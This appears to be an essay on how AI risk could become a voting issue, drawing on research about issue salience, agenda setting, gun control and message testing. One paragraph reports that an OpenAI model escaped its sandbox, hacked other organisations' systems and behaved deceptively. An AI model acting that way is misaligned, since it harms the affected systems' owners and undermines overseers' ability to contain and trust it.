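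The second way has limits too. If AI's weight is only 0.05, B would have to be about 4.4 units away on AI before she voted for A. Few candidates will take a position that far from a popular one, and those who hold it can usually describe it vaguely.

These numbers illustrate how the model works and aren't estimates of anyone's real weights. Squaring the distances is also an assumption. With plain distances, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.2 to one third. The model also leaves out party loyalty and trust. In late September 2026, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A voter who trusts neither party could give AI a heavy weight and still have nobody to reward with a vote.

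### Gun permits: strong feelings and few letters

American gun control is the best-studied case of a popular policy that legislators don't pass. Since 1972, the General Social Survey, a national survey, has included a question at least 25 times on whether people should need a police permit to buy a gun. Support has never fallen below 70%. A common explanation for the inaction was that opponents, though fewer, felt much more strongly.

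Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Attitude-action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control*, tested that explanation with a national survey and found it wrong. Supporters of permits reported slightly stronger feelings than opponents, but opponents were much more likely to have written a letter about the issue or given money to a group. Opponents who felt strongly tended to act, while strength of feeling among supporters was only weakly related to action.

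Schuman repeated the questions in 2011, and *The Gun Control Paradox*, published in Contexts, gives the results. 57% of respondents favoured permits and 43% opposed them. Supporters again said they felt more strongly, but opponents rated a candidate's position on permits as more important to their vote in a congressional election. The political scientist John Sides pointed out in Washington Monthly that this difference in importance was small in both surveys, while the difference in action between the two groups was large and had grown since the 1970s. In 2011, 13% of opponents had both written to an official and given money, compared with 3% of supporters.

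In a population of 1,000, those percentages would mean about 56 active opponents and 17 active supporters. A legislator would hear from more than three opponents for every supporter, even though supporters were the majority. Pew Research Center asked the same follow-up questions in January 2013, a month after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, and found the same pattern.

Most supporters of permits were like the retired teacher in the high-street example, who felt strongly about the plan but decided how to vote based on the schools. Stronger feelings would not have solved their problem, because they already felt more strongly than their opponents.

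Schuman and Presser suggested that the opponents were better organised, and the 2011 survey fits this. Of the opponents who had both written and given money, 34% belonged to the National Rifle Association (NRA), compared with 4% of other opponents. The survey doesn't show how many of these members acted because of the NRA, since people who already write letters and give money are also more likely to join. But an organisation makes it much easier for its members to act on their feelings when it tells them whom to contact, where to write and by when.

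Only 8% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly, so a few thousand people who write to Congress about AI safety would meet less opposition from other constituents than supporters of gun permits do. They would still face the industry's lobbyists.

### Issue publics, and whether people vote on what they call important

Converse was more hopeful elsewhere in the same 1964 essay. He argued that most people know little about most issues, but many belong to an issue public for one or two. The social psychologist Jon Krosnick developed this idea in detail in *Government policy and citizen passion* (Krosnick, 1990), which described the American public as many small groups, each passionate about a single issue, with most people belonging to very few of them. People join because of self-interest, loyalty to a social group or a deeply held value. Members think about the issue often,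 rarely change their minds about it and see larger differences between candidates on it.

*Attitude Strength*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, measures the size of an issue public as the share of adults who call the issue extremely important to them personally. For global warming, the share stayed around 15% for years, reached 26% in 2020 and was 21% in 2024. According to the group, these people are the most likely to write to representatives, volunteer and vote on the issue.

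There is only weak evidence that voters give more weight to the issues they call important. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, found no sign of this in American election surveys. Krosnick (1988), in *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation*, acknowledged that earlier studies had found little support, attributed this to their methods, and reported better results with improved ones. But only 2 of Krosnick's 13 estimates remained statistically significant after allowing for party and ideology.

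Leeper and Robison's *More Important, but for What Exactly?* (2020) is the most thorough test of whether agreement with a candidate on an issue predicts votes better among people who call that issue important. It used every American National Election Study from 1980 to 2008 that asked people to place themselves on an issue and rate its importance, which gave 48 cases. The effect was positive and statistically significant in only 8 cases, and it was negative in 12.

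This is hard to measure in real elections because people often adopt the positions of a candidate they already like, so Leeper and Robison also ran an experiment. In December 2016 they asked Americans where they stood on several issues and how important each one was. A week later, 743 of the same people chose between five pairs of invented presidential candidates, whose party, age, religion and policies varied at random. People preferred candidates who agreed with them, and they were about 22 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate from their own party. But for all five issues, people who called the issue important did not give it significantly more weight than other people did.

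In that experiment, Leeper and Robison told some people that the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed trade agreement, was probably not relevant to them. Those people then rated it as less important, but it affected their choices between candidates just as much as it affected other people's. Similarly, a campaign could raise the importance people give AI in polls without changing any votes.

The conclusion in the title of Good Authority's *What voters say is important doesn't actually affect their vote* (2024) is a little too strong. The effect was positive in three quarters of the 48 cases, which would be unlikely if importance made no difference. A small effect that varies from issue to issue fits the evidence better. Guntermann and Lenz, in *Still Not Important Enough?* (2022), a study of COVID-19 and the 2020 election, call the evidence "mixed at best", which seems fair.

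People may give some issues more weight than others but be unable to tell an interviewer which. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2019), in *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, inferred these weights from people's choices instead of asking about them directly. In January 2018 they surveyed 6,070 British people, who each gave a position on seven of 34 issues, choosing from five policy options for each. Respondents then chose three times between two invented candidates, who differed on three of those issues. The researchers estimated how much weight people gave each issue by measuring how much support candidates lost when respondents disagreed with them on it.

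Their score for an issue is the average penalty people would impose on one another's opinions:

χ = Σₖ Σₗ πₖ πₗ |ψₖ − ψₗ|

In this formula, πₖ is the share of people who prefer option k, and ψₖ is that option's position on the issue's scale. The researchers spread the options further apart when people punish disagreement more heavily. An issue scores high if people both disagree about it and care about the disagreement.

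The death penalty scored highest, at 0.85, even though Britain had abolished hanging for murder in 1969 and no major party was campaigning to bring it back. Britain's relationship with the European Union scored about the same, at 0.84. Private involvement in the National Health Service came 23rd, at only 0.41. People punished candidates severely for being far from them on the health service, but there was little disagreement about it, since nearly 80% wanted little or no private involvement and fewer than 5% wanted a lot.

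AI safety standards may be in a similar position to the health service. On an issue with two options, a 50–50 split gives a score of half the distance between them, while a split of 86 to 14 gives about a quarter. Support this broad therefore roughly halves the score, even if people care just as much. Openly opposing safety standards might lose a politician many votes, so a sensible opponent will praise them in public and let the bill die in committee. An experiment of this kind could show how heavily voters would punish open opposition, which a ranking of issues cannot.

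Hanretty and colleagues also observe that people who name an important issue often pick one they have heard a lot about. A rise in AI's ranking may therefore partly reflect news coverage, and have less effect on votes than campaigners hope. A low ranking may be misleading too, because an issue can be absent from politics and still be able to affect votes, as with the death penalty.

### How support for AI policy changes with the question

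In September 2026, pollsters found majorities for caution about AI in answer to several very different questions.

| Question | Who answered | Result | Pollster or sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 2,140 adults | 64%, 27% and 8% | AP-NORC, as reported by Ortutay and Sanders |
| "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 1,007 likely voters | Safety 76%, innovation 12% | None named in *Trump and AI* (2026) |
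| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | Adults | 86% in favour | Quinnipiac University |
| Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 1,000 registered voters | 58% opposed | Bryson Gillette, as reported by Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* |

In a survey, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette defined superintelligent AI as "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including research, strategy and persuasion. Among respondents, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

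Two of these questions include a trade-off, and large majorities still chose caution. Quinnipiac's mentioned slower development, and *Trump and AI* made people choose between safety and innovation. But neither trade-off is very concrete. Slower development sounds harmless to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast, and almost nobody is against safety. A question that named a specific loss, such as a more expensive pension fund or a Chinese lead in military AI, would be a harder test of support.

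Support depends very much on how far the policy goes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This is awkward for PauseAI, which cites public support for slowing down to argue for a halt. ControlAI can more directly cite the 58% in Bryson Gillette's findings who opposed what companies are doing as support for its proposed ban on superintelligence, although such opposition is not quite the same as support for an international ban that other countries might defy.

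Small changes in wording or sample also affect poll results. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll from the same month as AP-NORC's 64% in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast. In 2025, Rethink Priorities tested two versions of a statement about bias, privacy and similar harms. Average agreement was 1.4 for the statement alone and 1.0 when it also put those harms ahead of more speculative ones. People were willing to worry about both kinds of harm but less willing to dismiss either.

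Polling on gun permits gives some idea of how much a counterargument can reduce support. Schuman's question included the alternative view that a permit law would "interfere too much with the right of citizens to own guns", and 57% supported the law, compared with 74% in the General Social Survey a year earlier. Contexts attributes the difference to both the wording and how the pollsters conducted the survey, so the counterargument may explain only part of the 17 points. If support for AI safety standards fell by the same amount, it would drop from 86% to 69%, still a large majority. Opposition to superintelligence would drop from 58% to 41%.

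The most likely counterargument to a slowdown is that China will get ahead, and President Trump has already made it. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China a highly important aim for AI policy, compared with 8 in 10 for human control. That suggests the argument would persuade a minority, but people rated the two aims separately and didn't have to choose between them. Pollsters could test how persuasive the argument is by reading it to a random half of their sample.

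### Soft support and inactive support

Support for AI policy could be soft, meaning that people would abandon it once they heard the other side, or firm but inactive, like support for gun permits. Existing polls can't fully distinguish the two, because Dreksler and colleagues found no long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI, and even if the percentage in support stayed steady, people could be changing their minds in both directions. Interviewing the same people several times would show whether they were.

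In 1976 Massachusetts voters rejected a handgun ban by more than two to one. Bordua (1984), in *Gun Control and Opinion Measurement*, examined that defeat alongside national and state surveys and found that the gun lobby was more in tune with people who made strict gun control a priority. Raising the salience of an issue can therefore hurt a campaign with soft support if people look more closely at the policy and dislike what they find. A total ban on superintelligence carries more of this risk than a requirement for safety tests.

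Party leaders could also weaken support among people who don't give an issue priority. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* found that people who cared a great deal about an issue were less willing to follow Trump when he moved against their party's usual ideological direction, and more willing when he moved with it. Most Republicans don't give AI much weight, so they may put up little resistance if Trump campaigns hard against regulation. So far they haven't followed him, as 54% say AI is developing too fast, and 73% chose safety over innovation in *Trump and AI*. But many may not yet know that they disagree with him, since only 42% of Republicans in that poll thought he put innovation first, and 28% thought he put safety first.

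The general wish for caution looks fairly firm. It appears in both parties and holds across several question wordings, including one that mentions slower development. Support for any particular law is probably less firm. The Argument found that voters would back a universal basic income if AI caused some of the widespread problems people fear, but its editor, Jerusalem Demsas, remarked that the answer depends on whether people are imagining $15,000 a year or $50,000. Support for "regulation" must likewise depend on what people imagine it to involve.

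People can firmly support a policy for a long time without acting on it. Jain compares AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular beforehand, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. The voters who reacted already supported abortion rights, but they had assumed those rights were safe.

A campaign could find out which kind of support it has by reading supporters the best argument against its policy, asking a few months later whether they still agree with it, and offering those who do a letter to send to their representative. If many change their minds, the campaign should spend its money on answering the objections, preferably through people Republican voters trust, and put off any referendum. If they keep their opinion but never send the letter, more advertising about the danger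 will achieve little. They need an organisation that does what the NRA does for its members: tell them whom to write to and when, and remind them at the next election how their representative voted.

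## What makes an issue rise: events, news coverage and campaigning

An issue can become a priority because conditions get worse, something shocking happens, the news covers it more, or campaigners and politicians push it. These causes usually occur together. When a war goes badly, for example, more soldiers die, news coverage increases and politicians make speeches about it, so it is hard to tell what made voters care. Much of the research tries to separate these causes.

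### News coverage

*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, by McCombs and Shaw, is the best-known early test of agenda setting. It compared voters' concerns with news coverage during the 1968 presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, choosing people who had not firmly decided how to vote because the news seemed most likely to influence them. They asked each person to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also counted the stories on each issue in the nine newspapers, magazines and news programmes that supplied nearly all of the town's political news.

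The correlation between how much prominent coverage the main issues received and how much voters emphasised them was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match. But there were only five main issues, and foreign policy got far more coverage than most of the others, so one or two issues could account for much of the correlation. McCombs and Shaw also warned that correlations didn't prove that agenda setting exists. Editors may cover what they think readers already worry about, and the Vietnam War would have worried people even without coverage in papers such as the *Durham Morning Herald*.

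Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, got around this problem by editing the news. They had a few dozen residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watch what seemed to be the previous evening's network news every day for a week. For some viewers, they inserted old stories about weaknesses in American defence. Those viewers ranked defence sixth of eight national problems before the week and second afterwards. Defence's ranking barely changed among viewers who saw no such stories.

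Viewers also gave the problems they had seen in the news more weight when judging how well the president was doing, an effect called priming. This is closer to what campaigns need than a change in rankings. The weight people gave an issue seems to have changed, unlike in Leeper and Robison's trade experiment, although viewers were judging the president rather than deciding how to vote.

Iyengar and Kinder ran more of these experiments for their book *News That Matters* (1987). In one of them, 24% of viewers who saw no stories about energy named it among the country's three most important problems, compared with 50% of those who saw three stories and 65% of those who saw six. Effects this large are probably close to an upper limit, because the viewers had agreed to sit through the news and answered questions soon afterwards.

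Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White tested the effects of real news coverage in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), working with 48 American news outlets, most of them small. In each trial, a few outlets agreed to publish stories on the same subject, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two weeks in which they expected other news to be similar, then tossed a coin to decide which week the stories would run. The other week served as the comparison.

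Across 35 such trials, the stories produced about 13,000 extra Twitter posts on the subject over the week, equal to 63% of a normal day's posts. Posts rose by an average of about 9% a day, and by 19% on the first day. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved about 2 percentage points towards the view the articles took.

This is strong evidence that a few small outlets can start a national discussion, because the coin toss rules out that they were just following one. It is weaker evidence about salience. People who post on Twitter are not typical voters, and someone can post about immigration without ranking it any higher when they vote.

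If news coverage has this much influence, AI's low ranking needs explaining, because AI gets plenty of coverage. This may be partly because much AI news is about products, share prices and scientific results, which don't give readers a problem to name. It also matters which aspects of AI are covered. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field expanded from studying which issues are prominent to also studying which attributes of an issue are prominent. A year of stories about data centres and electricity bills could make AI a prominent issue without making loss of control any more prominent.

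### Conditions, and problems people do not meet directly

G. Ray Funkhouser's *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973) compared the number of articles on 14 issues in three American news magazines with answers to Gallup's most-important-problem question and with statistics on the problems themselves. The issues the magazines covered most were generally the ones people named most, with a correlation of 0.78. But coverage often diverged from events. Articles on Vietnam, campus protests and urban riots peaked a year or two before the war and the unrest did.

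Funkhouser's figures suggest that people were responding more to the magazines than to the statistics, but a single decade gives too few points to be sure. Roy Behr and Shanto Iyengar's *Television News, Real-World Cues, and Changes in the Public Agenda* (1985) used a more careful method. It used repeated polls from 1974 to 1980 to estimate how much CBS's evening news affected concern about energy, inflation and unemployment, after allowing for actual prices and job losses. It also checked whether public concern was driving the coverage. Coverage raised concern about energy and inflation, particularly when the story led the bulletin. Concern about unemployment followed the unemployment rate, with no clear effect from coverage.

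*The Variable Nature of News Media Influence* (Harold Zucker, 1978) had already proposed a reason for such differences. Zucker called a problem obtrusive if people meet it in their own lives, as they do when food prices rise. Most people learn about a distant oil spill only from the news. He found that rises in coverage came before rises in concern about pollution, drug abuse and energy, but not about the cost of living, unemployment or crime. Behr and Iyengar's result for unemployment fits this pattern, but their result for inflation doesn't, even though few problems are more obtrusive than rising prices. Zucker's rule is therefore better treated as a tendency.

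Loss of control and human extinction are extremely unobtrusive problems. Nobody has experienced either, so everything people believe about them comes from news, films, conversation or their own reasoning. Data centres are obtrusive to people who live next to one. Most other AI harms fall in between, because people experience the harm but not its cause. A worker knows that she has lost her job, but she may depend on the news to learn whether AI was the reason. The same is true of a household whose electricity bill has gone up.

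On Zucker's account, coverage should affect concern about catastrophe more than concern about prices, but nothing in daily life keeps concern about catastrophe going when coverage stops. Suppose that 70% of the concern people feel in one month carries over to the next. A burst of coverage that adds 2 percentage points to an issue's score will then add only about 0.7 points three months later. If the same amount of coverage continued every month, the gain would build towards 6.7 points, which is 2 ÷ (1 − 0.7). The 70% is invented, but if concern fades at all, a famous open letter can't keep an issue prominent for long by itself.

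Stories can also make a problem feel closer to people who have never experienced it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives after a policy failure. The system asks about their circumstances, works out how the failure would affect them, and suggests phrases as they write. In one experiment, 894 Americans either wrote such a story about a cyberattack on satellites, read an expert's account of such an attack, or used the system to write about something unrelated.

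People who wrote about the attack felt 0.38 standard deviations closer to the risk than those who read about it, and rated satellite security 0.50 standard deviations more important. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ, and half of one is a large effect for a few minutes of writing. But a similar experiment on science funding increased people's sense of closeness just as much and hardly changed their attitudes. Making a risk feel personal may therefore work best on subjects where people have few settled opinions. People also rated the importance of satellite security by itself, so it is unclear whether the effect would hold if they had to weigh it against other issues.

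### Focusing events

In a conversation published by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis for the public to give AI more priority. Political scientists have studied this possibility and call such crises "focusing events."

Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997) as one that is sudden and fairly rare. It must also do harm, or show that greater harm is possible, and the harm must be concentrated in one place or group. Finally, the public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time. This last condition matters because an industry that learns of a problem first has time to prepare its own account.

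Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the scale of a disaster did not determine how much it changed policy debates. After each earthquake, a community of scientists and engineers argued for measures they already wanted. Hurricanes did enormous damage, but there was no comparable group for them, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. Advocates can use an event to push for policy change, but only if they are prepared for it.

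For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the American government about health and transport policy over four years. He concluded that three things develop largely separately: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists work on, and the politics of elections, national mood and pressure groups. A government is likely to act when all three come together. Kingdon called this a policy window and observed that it usually closes quickly. The people who benefit most have often spent years refining a proposal and waiting for a problem to attach it to.

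If an AI system causes a serious blackout and nobody has drafted a workable law, Congress may hold hearings until the public loses interest. If a bill is ready but the majority party's leaders oppose it, the hearings may still not lead to a law. Raising salience helps draw attention to the problem and build political support, but it doesn't produce a proposal. Kingdon's model is easier to apply to the past than to the future, since whenever a government fails to act, one can find something that was missing. Its practical advice to prepare proposals in advance is still sound, because a campaign can't draft a good law in the two weeks after a disaster.

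Anthony Downs explained why public attention to a problem is short-lived in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). In his issue-attention cycle, only experts worry about a problem for years. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving it quickly. Next they learn how much money a solution would take or what benefits they would have to give up. Some get discouraged, some feel threatened and some get bored, and their attention moves to a newer problem. Interest settles at a low level with occasional revivals, though it usually stays higher than before the cycle began. Agencies and laws created while people were enthusiastic often remain after interest fades.

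Downs limited this cycle to problems that hurt only a minority, arose from arrangements benefiting many people or a powerful few, and were not exciting enough to hold an audience. Catastrophic AI risk fits this description except for the last part. AI keeps producing new capabilities and incidents, so journalists can find fresh stories more easily than they could with smog. Voters seem to expect attention to grow. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 74% thought AI would become a more important political issue. But a slowdown has drawbacks that most people have not yet had to consider, and Downs's account suggests that enthusiasm will be hardest to maintain once they do.

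Events can also fail to draw much public attention. In the summer of 2026, news emerged that an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked other organisations' systems and behaved deceptively. People called this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. It resembles the kind of warning that campaigners had long expected to change the debate, but when the research firm Engagious described it to focus groups that August, most participants had never heard of it.

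### What campaigners can do

Campaigners can't usually cause the events in Birkland's studies, but they can influence what people hear about and how they understand it.

King and colleagues' trials resembled a coordinated press campaign, since several outlets ran stories on one subject in the same week. Campaign groups could try to get similar coverage by giving a new report or an interview to several small outlets at once. They would have less control than the researchers had, because editors would decide whether and when to publish.

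They can also stage events of their own. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a randomised trial of how news coverage of such events affects readers. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protests published over two years and drew 100 at random, giving widely read articles a better chance of selection. They then compared 2,573 people who had just read one of the articles with 649 who had read none. Reading an article made people more likely to name the environment as a top problem for the country. This evidence is unusually relevant because the trial used real coverage, including hostile coverage, and measured salience instead of agreement. But people answered straight after reading, when the subject was fresh in their minds, so the trial can't show how many would still have named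 the environment a month later.

After an event, campaigners can explain what it means. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) shows how much that explanation can matter. In a dial test, listeners turn a dial to record their reactions to a speech moment by moment. Engagious ran two rounds, in July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Both versions of the speech began with present harms, such as lost jobs and harm to children, and then moved on to catastrophe.

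In July the speech supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the speech described the Hugging Face incident instead, and Engagious reports that participants no longer saw talk of catastrophe as scaremongering. These were focus groups without random assignment, and the August speech differed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Still, the comparison suggests that an incident few people noticed can persuade people once someone explains it to them.

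Finally, campaigners can win over leaders whose statements journalists will report. Lance Bennett argued in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations* (1990) that reporters tend to cover only the range of views they find among officials. If so, one senator who talks about losing control of AI may bring the issue more coverage than many experts would. Jeffrey Cohen's *Presidential Rhetoric and the Public Agenda* (1995) found that the public became more concerned about a subject when the president gave it more space in the State of the Union address, though on most subjects the effect was gone by the end of the year.

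Warnings from leaders and experts may be better at attracting journalists than at persuading readers. Besides Engagious's findings on conservatives, an earlier online test, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, also suggests this. People read various arguments that AI is dangerous and said how likely they thought disaster was before and after. The argument from expert opinion performed worst. On average, people rated every argument between 2 and 3 out of 5 for how compelling it was, including one that the researcher had added only as a control.

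### Experiments on AI messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of messages in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which warnings would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, a person saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

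Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while people more often picked the other three themes as least persuasive. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons, though they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The number of voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely also counts against the idea that people refuse to consider it.

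The results support narrower conclusions than the paper's advice to campaigners suggests. The survey compared messages with each other, so even the lowest-ranked message may have worked. Without a group that saw no messages, the survey can't show whether the extinction messages made people more willing to act, less willing, or neither. A compelling message also doesn't necessarily lead to political action. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

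Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial that came closer to measuring action. According to its account in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, it tested 11 arguments about AI's harms on 3,467 people. Arguments about AI's environmental effects increased willingness to act the most. Job losses ranked much lower, although they are the harm people mention most often without prompting. Extinction came last, as in the earlier study, but the two studies' results for job losses differ. That difference could come from the wording of the messages or from the different outcomes measured, and it is a reason not to treat either ranking as fixed.

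Social Change Lab also found that anger was more strongly associated with action than fear was. This comparison was not randomised, so people already inclined to act may have been quicker to get angry. The same caution applies to the lesson that campaign messages should provoke anger.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on political speeches about AI and jobs, with 11,418 people surveyed in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement from an imaginary politician, and others read nothing. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from about 64%, but had no significant effect on the share willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced the share willing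 to sign by about 3 points.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue makes people less ready to mobilise, and that this helps explain why politicians avoid it. That conclusion is too strong for campaigns that warn of harm, because the pessimistic statement did not reduce mobilisation. The finding is still discouraging for them, because the statement made more people want the government to act but did not make more people willing to do anything about it. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, the statements' effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

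Longer and more personal persuasion can have a bigger effect on beliefs, at least among people who choose to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But the audience had come to hear about AI risk and began with a high median estimate, so the result is weak evidence about the general public.

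None of these AI experiments had people rank AI against other national problems. Social Change Lab's original proposal, in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, was to measure intentions and actions such as signing a petition or joining a group. Those measures don't show whether a message would move AI up a voter's list of concerns. The protest trial used an open question to measure this for the environment, and the same question would be easy to add to a trial of AI messages.

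### Whether to lead with extinction or with nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns should start with jobs, children and relationships, then use the attention to win laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. Their example is the public reaction to suicides linked to chatbots. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction and rose only when those stories appeared in August 2025. A government could respond to such deaths with safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for companies and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could later help against larger dangers. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single policy agenda called "the environment".

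ControlAI takes the opposite view and argues that people need to hear specifically about extinction, because a general dislike of AI produces half-measures. The main objection to starting with nearer harms is that concern about them may never extend to catastrophic risks. A parent worried about chatbots could be satisfied by an age limit. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns could stall at such measures, and say organisers would have to deliberately connect nearer harms to catastrophic risks. This had not happened by mid-2025, when a Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) described existing protests against AI as scattered, local and focused on specific harms.

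Engagious's first round offers some direct evidence for the objection. The speech began with present harms, as Trippenbach and colleagues would recommend, and participants still didn't find catastrophe plausible. Their concern about jobs and children did not extend to catastrophe until a real incident connected the two.

Research on whether different AI worries compete has mostly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that it doesn't, according to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). People who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. This removes one objection to talking about extinction. It doesn't show that stories about current harms raise concern about extinction, as a strategy of campaigning on current harms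 to build that concern would require. The two issues could also still compete for newspaper space or legislative time, which are much more limited than the number of things a person can worry about.

Which harms a campaign should stress depends partly on the policy it wants. Engagious found that, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, people supported six measures, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and a way to switch systems off in a crisis. A campaign for those measures can probably win support by stressing nearer harms, such as lost jobs and high electricity bills. This is harder for a campaign to ban superintelligence, because those harms are reasons to tax or regulate AI, and most people who care about them would accept much less than a ban.

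The best message also depends on whom the campaign is trying to reach. Message tests report averages, and an argument that doesn't move most people may still persuade a few to volunteer their time. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that early warnings of mortal danger moved people already working on AI safety to act, and regard them as unusual for that reason. An issue public consists of unusual people, and a campaign may find them more easily with the message that came last in both surveys.

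## Issues that rose through campaigning

When an issue rises in salience, campaigners tend to claim the credit, and a graph with the campaign's start date marked on it can look convincing. The claim is believable if salience rose after the campaign began, the underlying problem had not worsened enough to explain the rise, no outside event fits the timing as well as the campaign does, and salience rose more in the places or groups most exposed to the campaign than in the rest.

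Comparing places matters because something else nearly always changes during a campaign. Suppose the share of people naming an issue rises from 4% to 10% in towns where campaigners marched, and from 3% to 7% in similar towns where they didn't. Only 2 points of the 6-point rise can be attributed to the campaign, (10 − 4) − (7 − 3), since the other 4 would probably have come anyway. That estimate may be too high, because campaigners often march where people already care, and concern there may have been growing faster to begin with. It may also be too low if the marches made the national news, since the campaign would then have produced some of the rise in the other towns.

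### Civil rights, 1963–65

In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, 48% did, according to *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020), a study of how Black-led protests affected news coverage, Congress and voters. Gallup's *Race Relations as the Nation's Most Important Problem* shows that the share peaked at 52% that September, after the March on Washington.

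By 1963, Southern states had enforced segregation for more than sixty years. It had not suddenly become worse, and federal courts were slowly dismantling it. That April, Martin Luther King's organisation began sit-ins and marches in Birmingham, Alabama. In May, the city's police turned dogs and fire hoses on the marchers, many of them schoolchildren.

Wasow recounts that the organisers chose Birmingham, and later Selma, because they thought the local police chiefs would lose their tempers and shock white moderates who had paid little attention. Selma was also close to television stations in Montgomery. Organisers often held protests in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. Birmingham was a focusing event, but the campaign did much to bring it about, so it doesn't count as an outside cause.

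A more serious rival explanation is that politicians led and the public followed. President Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill on television in June 1963, and many political scientists think leaders largely determine what the public worries about. To see who was leading whom, Wasow collected about 275,000 front-page headlines from seven newspapers between 1960 and 1972, along with records of protests, polls and speeches in Congress. He then checked whether one series helped to predict another. In simplified form, the test uses an equation such as:

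headlines today = a + b × headlines yesterday + c × protests yesterday

If adding yesterday's protests to past coverage clearly improves the prediction of future coverage, then protests contain information that past coverage doesn't. Nonviolent protests did improve predictions of headlines and congressional speeches about civil rights. In monthly data, they also helped predict how many people named civil rights as the main problem. Speeches in Congress had an influence of their own, so politicians were not merely following.

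The protests may have predicted these changes without causing them. For example, organisers could have timed a march to coincide with a debate in Congress that reporters were going to cover anyway. The polling series is also the weakest, because pollsters asked the question at irregular intervals and Wasow had to estimate the missing months. But the links were specific to the kind of protest. Wasow ran 18 checks on mismatched pairs, such as whether nonviolent protests predicted headlines about riots, and 17 found no reliable link.

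Counties near protests also changed more. Among counties that were at least 90% white, those within 100 miles of a nonviolent protest gave Democratic presidential candidates about 1.6 percentage points more of the vote than similar counties farther away. This result is about votes rather than the problems people named, but votes are harder to change. The campaign accounts for most of the rise.

The rise in concern about civil rights lasted about two years. In several Gallup surveys between September 1963 and September 1964, a quarter or more of Americans named race. In February 1965, a month before the main marches at Selma, 26% named civil rights and 29% named the war in Vietnam, which had overtaken it (Pew Research Center, 2020). By May 1966 civil rights had fallen to 9%, according to figures that the Nixon Foundation (2008) took from Gallup's printed volumes.

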